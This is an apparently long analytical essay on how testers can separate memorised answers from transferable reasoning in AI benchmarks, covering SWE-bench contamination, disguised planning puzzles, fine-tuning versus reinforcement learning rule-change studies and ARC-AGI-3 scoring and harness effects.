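Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning depends on knowledge. In their view, AI systems can now reliably automate a type of task if the pretraining data covers the subject well enough and something can check the answers. They add that within a covered subject, a model can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from those in its training data. They cite the 2025 successes in mathematics and programming contests as support.

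Those successes fit the claim but hardly test it, because nobody measured the models' knowledge of the subject separately from their scores. Without that measurement, one can always explain a success or failure afterwards by saying that the training data did or didn't cover the subject well enough. A proper test would first count the relevant material in the training data, then use that count to predict the score.

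CompressARC, a small program by Liao and Gu in the same competition, starts from random weights and trains only on the one puzzle it has to solve. It has 76,000 parameters, very few for a neural network, and solves 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor. Because the network has no pretraining, none of the puzzles can be familiar to it. Some of them must therefore be solvable using only their own examples and whatever the designers built into the network, so a larger model's success on them needn't come from stored knowledge, even if the model has plenty.

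### Fresh and generated tasks

A model can't have stored the answer to a task that didn't exist when its training ended. Testers can therefore collect tasks that appeared after the *training cut-off*, the date of the newest material in the training data. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 software repairs that appeared after the model's release. Using the release date is safer than using the cut-off, since a stated cut-off may cover pretraining but not later fine-tuning.

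A new task may still be of a familiar kind. An agent that has stored ALFWorld's commands, the usual places for food and the order of steps would probably solve a new heating task there. Also, once people publish new tasks, the next model may train on them.

A tester can write a program that generates new tasks instead of waiting for them. A generator that puts each of 20 objects in any of 15 places can make 15²⁰ different kitchens, more than 10²³. A stored transcript from one kitchen is almost useless in the next. But if the microwave is the only way to heat an object in these kitchens, one stored heating procedure works in all of them, so the number of possible layouts is a poor guide to how many different problems the generator produces. A developer who has the generator can also use it to make unlimited practice material.

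### Asking the model what it remembers

Another approach is to give the model too little information to work out an answer and see whether it produces the answer anyway. Researchers have done this repeatedly with SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software. Its makers collected bug reports, called issues, from public Python projects on the website GitHub, and the code changes, or patches, that programmers wrote to fix them. An agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks, taken from 12 projects, that software engineers checked for clarity. The issues, the code and the fixes are all public.

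*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models each task's issue and the project's name, but no code, and asked for the location of the faulty file. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The paper repeated the test on older SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, newer issues from the same 12 projects, and issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

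In a separate test, they deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the real one, where a token is a word or part of a word. The table gives the results for the highest-scoring model in each test.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | o3 names the file | o3, issues without paths or imports | Claude 4 Opus, overlap with the real code |
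|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

Liang and colleagues summarise the file-naming result as up to 76 per cent inside the benchmark and up to 53 per cent outside it, but their chart shows 55 per cent for o3 and 56 per cent for Claude 4 Opus on the outside projects. The gap is about 20 points either way.

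Some issues reveal the location. One, about a fault in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, includes code that imports `linear_model`, which points to the right folder. Liang and colleagues therefore excluded every issue that mentioned a path or an import and recalculated the scores. The scores fell everywhere, but the gap remained.

It is less clear whether the gap reflects memory of the projects or of specific answers. A programmer who has worked on scikit-learn for years could also name many of the faulty files from a description, using facts about the environment. The 55 per cent that o3 scored on outside projects suggests that it knows many such facts too. The drop inside the 12 projects, from 76 per cent on old issues to 59 per cent on new ones, is better evidence of stored answers, because knowing a project's layout should help with both.

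Even that comparison has weaknesses. Most of the newer issues appeared after data collection for SWE-bench ended, but not necessarily after the models' training ended. Files also move as a project develops, so the model's knowledge of the layout may be out of date. For the outside projects, a file is harder to guess in a very large codebase such as PyTorch's, and Liang and colleagues don't report how the projects compare in size. The overlap figures are stronger evidence of memorization, because Claude 4 Opus reproduced the Verified code about twice as closely as code from newer issues in the same projects when given the same kind of information.

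Chen and colleagues tested more recent models by revealing each issue piece by piece. Human experts judged whether the model had added correct details that weren't in the prompt. For every model, they found signs of recall in more than 65 per cent of the Verified tasks, and recall of the fix or its tests in more than 18 per cent. The second figure matters more, because the first includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function.

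A model that recites a fix must have been exposed to it somewhere, unless the fix is so short that any competent programmer would write the same line. Failure to recite a fix is weaker evidence that the task is new, because the model may have trained on the task without being able to recite it, or the tester may have prompted it the wrong way. Testers can also run the same probe on tasks created after the model's release, where any apparent recall must be inference or luck. The rate of apparent recall on those tasks gives a baseline for the older ones.

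### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two connected reasons, contaminated training data and faulty tests.

OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that gives the function a different name fails. Other tests check for features that the issue doesn't request.

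Such a task accidentally tests memory. An agent that remembers the original fix can pass, but one that reasons well from the issue will usually fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version had introduced it. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the task's original fix. Either way, this knowledge let it pass a test that it would not have passed by reasoning from the issue.

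To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. GPT-5 could see the real fix and might have revealed it to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI concluded that all the models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

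The faults also limit how high an agent can score without inside knowledge. The 59.4 per cent comes to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so such an agent should reach at most about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, though it had earlier put the error rate at only 5 to 10 per cent.

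An agent that never saw the fix in training could still look it up during the test, because a software project usually comes with a record of its later changes. Epoch therefore deletes those changes from the record and cuts off internet access.

Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches.

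OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because its probes had found less contamination there and no model reproducing a complete fix from memory. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the Pro tasks were also broken. By then the best models passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks. If 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. For the others, we can't tell from the score whether the model relied on memory, picked up the project's conventions or guessed well.

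### Reading a gap between familiar and fresh tasks

Suppose an agent solves 160 of 200 familiar tasks (80 per cent) and 55 of 100 new ones (55 per cent). The gap is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

If the two sets are equally hard, the gap comes from familiarity. It will also understate how many answers the agent has stored, because the agent could have solved some of those tasks anyway. Let *m* be the share of familiar tasks with stored answers, and assume that the agent solves all of these and 55 per cent of the others:

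0.80 = *m* + 0.55 (1 − *m*)

This gives *m* = 0.56, so a gap of 25 points would mean that the agent had stored answers to more than half of the familiar tasks.

But the fresh tasks may simply be harder. To find out, the tester needs a reference solver that can't have stored the answers to either set, such as skilled programmers who don't know the projects, or an older model whose training ended before both sets appeared. Suppose this solver manages 60 per cent of the familiar tasks and 40 per cent of the fresh ones. Difficulty then accounts for 20 of the 25 points, and only 5 are left for familiarity:

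(80 − 55) − (60 − 40) = 5

The margin of error on that remainder is about 16 points, even if the reference solver attempted every task, so these results are not evidence of recall. If the reference solver had scored 60 per cent on both sets, the whole gap would have remained.

Subtracting points assumes that harder tasks lower every solver's score by the same number of points, which is only roughly true. Another option is to assume that they reduce every solver's odds of success by the same factor. The reference solver's odds fall from 60:40 to 40:60, a factor of 0.44. Applying this factor to the agent's odds of 80:20 predicts a score of 64 per cent on the fresh tasks, so the unexplained part of the agent's drop is 9 points instead of 5. When the answer depends this much on the method, the tester needs more tasks or a better match between the sets.

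Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified but only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.3 per cent) from after its release. Familiarity probably explains a good part of this gap of almost 30 points, because disguising the projects' names and layout lowered the model's score by 11.2 points on the Verified tasks and not at all on the fresh ones. The researchers didn't test a reference solver, and nobody can say how the other 18 points divide between harder tasks and memories that survived the disguise.

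### Successes without a stored answer

Contamination can't explain everything that recent models do. METR measures models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Its earlier tasks were too short to give reliable readings above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, and found that models were still improving rapidly on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

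METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. A model can't complete such a task by reproducing a memorized solution, because the right next step depends on what it has just done. It could still rely on memorized debugging methods, and developers have good reason to train those. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the topics of METR's earlier tasks were public and that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long. A developer could train for those topics, even by accident, without seeing the tasks.

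The models did worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Chollet and colleagues' account roughly predicts this, since one of their two conditions is that something can check the answers, but the models would also do worse if these tasks were simply harder.

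AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics. Their training data contained no proof to recall, unless everyone had overlooked an old paper. The definitions, lemmas and techniques were all available, though, and a new proof may combine known techniques in an order that nobody had tried. Chollet and colleagues expected new scientific results of this sort in subjects that the training data covers well, so a new theorem doesn't refute them. A proof that used a technique absent from the literature would be much harder for them to explain, and recognising one would take a mathematician who knows the field.

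## Change the names or the rules and compare scores

Even an unpublished environment may resemble something in a model's training data. Testers can instead take a familiar environment and change its names, its rules or both.

### Four versions of one kitchen

Suppose a tester builds a simulated kitchen in four versions. In the ordinary kitchen, the agent heats an apple by putting it in the microwave and then switching the microwave on. The renamed kitchen has the same rules, but the apple is called a "dax", the microwave is called a "florp", and the commands are nonsense words. The altered kitchen keeps the ordinary names, but the agent has to switch on the empty microwave before putting the apple in. The last kitchen has both changes. In all four, the instructions state every rule in full, so an agent that can reason from them has the information it needs to heat the apple.

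The altered rule reverses two steps and adds none, which should keep the task about equally hard. Making the microwave cool and the fridge heat wouldn't work, because once both appliances have nonsense names, swapping what they do only exchanges the labels. The last kitchen would then be the same puzzle as the renamed one.

| Kitchen | If transferable reasoning does the work | If stored answers or facts do the work | If stored procedures do the work |
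|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | High score | High score | High score |
| Renamed | Slightly lower | Low | High if the agent recognises the procedure from the rules, low if it needs the usual words |
| Altered | Slightly lower | Low, with plans that suit the ordinary kitchen | Low, with the steps in the old order |
| Renamed and altered | About the same as in the renamed kitchen | Low, but perhaps higher than in the altered kitchen, because the words no longer mislead | Low if the agent recognises the task and uses the old order |

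The scores in the next table are invented. They show one agent's results on 200 tasks in each kitchen.

| Invented scores | Ordinary rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 90% | 50% |
| Nonsense names | 75% | 65% |

Altering the rule costs this agent 40 points when the names are ordinary, but only 10 when they are nonsense:

(90 − 50) − (75 − 65) = 30

The margin of error on the 30 points is about 12 points either way. If the new rule were simply harder to follow, the score should have fallen about as far with nonsense names. More likely, words like "microwave" led the agent to use the usual order of steps despite its instructions. The tester can check this by running the failed plans in the ordinary kitchen, where many of them should succeed if this explanation is right.

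But the agent also solves 65 per cent of the tasks when both the names and the rule are unfamiliar. Facts about apples and microwaves can't explain that, although a very general stored procedure, such as checking each step against the stated rules, could. The subtraction is also unreliable when any score is close to 0 or 100, because the score has little room to fall or rise.

The best-known published tests make only one of the two changes.

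### Planning puzzles in disguise

Researchers in automated planning describe their puzzles in a formal language called PDDL. The description lists the permitted actions, along with each action's conditions and effects. For instance, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a road connects the cities, and afterwards it is in London. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

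Researchers disguise a puzzle by replacing every meaningful name with an arbitrary one. "Drive truck Paris London" might become "xqv b2k m9r t4w". The conditions and effects of each action stay the same, so the same plan works once the names are translated. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

Blocksworld is the best-known puzzle that researchers have disguised. The solver moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a target. Results on the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, became a standard argument that language models can't plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) recount in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that early models solved almost no disguised puzzles, and some solved none. The puzzles they failed were small. Blocksworld puzzles in PlanBench, an often-used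 collection, had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps.

Corrêa and colleagues tested models on much harder puzzles in a study that first appeared as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They generated 45 new puzzles in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. For each puzzle, the model received the rules, a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan.

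| Solver | Ordinary names, solved out of 360 | Random names, solved out of 360 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | none |

On puzzles without meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini solved 14 fewer of these disguised puzzles than ordinary ones, a drop small enough that chance may explain part of it. In one domain, Transport, it solved more disguised puzzles than ordinary ones, 34 against 30.

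Random names don't always hide a puzzle's identity. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer puzzles in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 on the others. If it had depended on recognising the puzzles, its score should have fallen more on the domains it didn't recognise. The model could still have used a stored method without naming the puzzle it came from, but recalling the domain can't explain most of its successes.

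### Lost knowledge or extra load

A lower score after renaming doesn't show that a model had memorised the original puzzles. Ordinary names also help a model that reasons, because "Paris" is easier to keep track of than "m9r". People who understand a card game would also slow down if someone replaced every term in it with a nonsense word.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned at much greater length on the disguised puzzles. It sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some puzzles only because it ran out of tokens. A tester can raise the limit and see whether the gap in scores closes. If it does, the disguised names mostly made the puzzles require more reasoning.

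Comparing domains can also help, because if a model relies on recall, renaming should hurt most on the puzzles that appear most often in its training data. DeepSeek-R1's scores fit this pattern, but plan length could also explain them. After renaming, its score fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld, one of the most widely used planning puzzles, but only from 38 to 34 in the less familiar Spanner domain. Spanner plans take about 20 steps, while Blocksworld plans can run to more than a thousand, and keeping track of random names for that long would also produce a large fall.

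The most direct control is to give people the same two versions. Corrêa and colleagues didn't do this, but other researchers have done it with letter puzzles, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which altering the puzzles lowered GPT-3's or GPT-4's scores but not people's. This is evidence against extra load as the whole explanation for those older models. Nobody has made the comparison for current models on planning puzzles.

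### Training on one rule and testing on another

Renaming doesn't change the rules, so a model can still use a stored procedure if it recognises where the procedure applies. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules instead. They compared what one model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, learned from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning.

In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of these face cards. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through real streets. It trained with compass commands such as "turn north" and had to use relative ones such as "turn left" in the test. The instructions always stated the current rule.

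Chu and colleagues first gave the model some supervised fine-tuning so that it would write answers in a usable format. They then trained that model further with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows scores under the changed rules. Card scores are the share of hands solved, and navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

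| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Every row compares the same model on the same test before and after training, so the difficulty of the new rule can't explain the drops in score. The text navigator could use relative directions well until fine-tuning on compass directions removed the ability. Switching between the two kinds of directions is partly a change of names, since the streets stay the same and only the commands differ, so the card game is the cleaner test of an altered rule.

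It is also where reinforcement learning helped least. The trained model still failed on about 85 per cent of the hands. The gain was about half a point when the model could submit one answer per hand, and six points when it could submit ten, with feedback from a checker after each failed answer. Reinforcement learning may therefore have worked partly by teaching the model to correct itself after feedback.

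Chu and colleagues also changed the model's visual input without changing the rules. They trained the model on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. Reinforcement learning raised the number of successful routes from 3 to 14 (16.7 to 77.8 per cent), while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 2. The effect is large, but it was measured on only 18 routes.

They then tried to improve supervised fine-tuning with more varied examples, which included mistakes and the checker's replies. The model still did badly under the new rule, and they concluded that the problem was the training method, not the data. But the examples varied only in the attempts. Face cards still counted as 10 in every example, so the model could ignore the sentence about their value without doing worse in training.

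### What varied prompts and worked reasoning change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that was the problem in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the same card game and Sokoban with small Qwen and Llama models. In Sokoban, they renamed the commands, so that "up" might become "1", and told the model about the change.

After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen model solved 98 per cent of Sokoban puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones. Lin and colleagues then built what they call a fake environment, which tells the model to use the new commands but accepts only the original ones. The model solved 93 per cent of the puzzles there. It could still solve them, but it ignored the instructions and kept using original commands such as "up".

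Lin and colleagues varied the prompts in the training examples, using random words for the commands and different values for the face cards. They also replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows the Qwen model's results.

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Cards, original rule | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 61% | 6% |
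| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 78% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 93% | 80% |

Varied prompts almost solved the problem of renamed commands. But on Chu and colleagues' own rule change, they raised the score by only one point, while worked reasoning raised it by 80. Varied prompts worked well when the new value for face cards was small and the model only had to accept the change. It scored 71 per cent when all face cards counted as 5. Values above 10 also required arithmetic the model hadn't practised, and it needed worked reasoning for that.

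These results undermine the claim that supervised fine-tuning can only memorise. They are weaker evidence on whether it is as good as reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned models were imitating worked reasoning from the successful attempts of a larger Qwen model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on each task. Lin and colleagues also chose the version of each model with the best average test score, which somewhat inflates all the results.

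In a 2026 reply, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues trained their models without long worked reasoning. In their experiments, models trained on such reasoning often got worse at other subjects before they got better, so an early test would have missed the improvement. They also trained models on worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game. After this training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters improved from 77.8 to 91.5 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and from 44.1 to 53.0 per cent on graduate-level science questions. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained less than a point on the mathematics. Ren and colleagues suggest that the stronger model learned procedures such as backtracking and checking, while weak models tend to copy the length of the reasoning.

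Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning typically used eight attempts at each question, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they matched the total number of attempts, at about 138,000, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics did as well on other kinds of reasoning as reinforcement learning did. It did better with a suitable mixture of examples, though most of that mixture again came from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

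Neither 2026 study changes a rule the model has learned, so neither repeats Chu and colleagues' test. The dispute also continues. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) concludes, from a study of models' internal features, that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning memorises. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) leans towards attributing the difference to training conditions.

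The training method is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has memorised a rule. Testers can learn more by checking whether the rule ever varied in training, and then varying it in the test. As in the fake environment, they should also score each failed answer by the old rule. If most of the failed answers would have been correct under that rule, the agent has a skill but isn't adapting it.

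### Right answers from the wrong rule

An agent can also give the right answer for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Beger and colleagues looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles in the style of ARC. Each puzzle illustrates a simple concept, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". The researchers asked three models from 2025 to produce the final grid and state the rule they had found. They then classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect.

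In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as numbers, and its rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, so changing them could make the rule fail.

The models solved the puzzles both as text and as images, and could run Python code. People saw only images, and produced the right grid 73 per cent of the time.

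| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The percentages for intended rules in text combine Beger and colleagues' separate figures for right and wrong grids.

With text input, o3 was slightly more accurate than people. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids, and the same share of Gemini's, came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. The human figure could be too low, because the researchers couldn't classify another 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct grids. Even so, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule.

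With images, accuracy understates the models' ability to find the rule. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often got the size of a grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. With text, formatting errors can also make accuracy understate ability. Claude's score without Python rose from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent once the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

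A model's stated rule is reasonable evidence of how it reached its answer, since the rule matched the grid in more than 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. It isn't proof, because a model could produce the grid first and then describe it. People might also use number shortcuts if they received the puzzles as numbers, but nobody has tested this.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily memorised, either. Claude seems to have worked out its rule about the second-smallest number from the examples. Such a model is reasoning, but from features that won't carry over to a new setting, which is a problem for the claim that its reasoning is *transferable*.

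Beger and colleagues followed up with a renaming test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". Averaged over two runs, the score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in their usual numerical form. Extra load may play a part here too, since models have probably processed far more grids of digits than grids of punctuation.

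A tester could separate these explanations by swapping the digits around, so that every 3 becomes a 7, for example. The grids would look as ordinary as before, but knowledge of the usual colour codes would mislead the model, and rules about larger and smaller numbers would often fail. If the score fell with symbols but not with swapped digits, the likely cause would be that the symbols were unfamiliar. If it fell with swapped digits too, the model must have been relying on the particular numbers.

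## Separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it

Renaming objects or reversing a rule changes the environment but not the agent. A tester can also change only the harness, the software around the model, while keeping the model and environment fixed. On ARC-AGI-3's games, a change of harness raised one model's score by 36 to 60 points, depending on how much the model reasoned, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

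If a harness includes an instruction for the kitchen agent to look in the fridge first, it supplies task knowledge, and most people would discount the agent's success. An instruction to guess what each appliance does, test the guess and revise it is harder to classify. It contains nothing about kitchens, but it supplies a general method for working things out, and the agent should already have one if the transferable-reasoning explanation is right.

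### A game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the agent a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's prompt at launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise only explained how replies work. The game stands still until the agent acts, then shows the new grid, sometimes after a short animation. When the agent completes a level, it moves on to a harder one.

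*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of the public game ls20, in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. An agent has to use actions to discover how the game works. It might begin by pressing a key and seeing part of the picture shift, which suggests that the key controls movement. It tries the other keys and finds the other directions. Then it touches a marker and the symbol turns, so the marker probably rotates symbols. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. On the third level, another marker changes the symbol from orange to blue, and an agent that had assumed the colour was fixed has to revise its theory.

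Luck helps very little. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. The designers generally limited random play to one win in 10,000 attempts, but they relaxed that limit for opening levels because those serve as tutorials.

ARC Prize built 135 games for the benchmark. It published 25, put 55 in a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and put 55 in a fully private set for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and, by design, share few rules with them, so a public score can't be compared with a semi-private one. Developers can also adjust a harness to the public games as they build it, so ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

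### How the score works

The score compares the agent's actions with those of people playing for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and takes someone near the middle, such as the third of five. That person's count, *h*, is the human baseline. If the agent needs *a* actions, then

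level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the person took 20 actions and the agent took 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 25 per cent. Squaring makes waste expensive, and an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1 per cent. An agent that beats the baseline can earn a little extra, up to 115 per cent for a level according to the text of *ARC-AGI-3*. (The printed formula squares the cap of 1.15, which would allow 132 per cent.)

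Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, and the weights add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes 40 actions instead of 20 on the fourth, and never completes the fifth:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 47%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 or 67 per cent here, so extra credit on easy levels can't make up for an unfinished hard one. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

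Under this design, very different agents can get the same score. An agent that completes every level but takes 26 per cent more actions than the baseline scores about 63 per cent, and so does one that plays as efficiently as people but gets stuck before the last levels of many games. A tester who wants to know whether an agent worked out the rules should therefore also look at how many levels it completed.

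ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning, running code or trying moves in a simulation. A harness that moves trial and error from the game into a simulation will therefore raise the score, even if the agent makes just as many attempts in total.

### Results on the hidden games

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch in March 2026, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 per cent when ARC Prize analysed 160 of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

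In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure in its summary.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) lists scores for it and other models in both harnesses, taken from the results the foundation released on 4 December.

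| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |

The ranking of the models depends on the harness. In the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points over the model that got a perfect score in a different one.

From March to September, the best score without preserved reasoning rose from half a per cent to 62.7 per cent. The set-up at launch was much like the later standard harness, since it carried the model's whole reply into the next turn, so most of the rise must come from the models. But it needn't all come from better reasoning. ARC Prize says in a post about its competition that the hidden set means the games "can't be memorized", but this is true only of their solutions. Developers had the public games from March, and a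 model trained on imitations of them could have learned habits that suit the whole format, such as pressing each key once at the start and watching what moves.

### What better memory adds

OpenAI tested the effect of memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored much lower than the company expected. Sol produces private reasoning before each reply. The official harness discards that reasoning once the model has acted, so at the next turn the model has only the replies themselves from its earlier output. These may show that it pressed the third key, but not which theory it was testing.

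OpenAI ran Sol in its own harness with two settings switched on. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaced the history with a shorter version before it grew too long for the model to read at once. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of the public game cd82, where no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. Its overall score tripled, but the comparison can't show how much each setting contributed because OpenAI switched on both together.

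ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with different harnesses and different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives each run's score and its total cost, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
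|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

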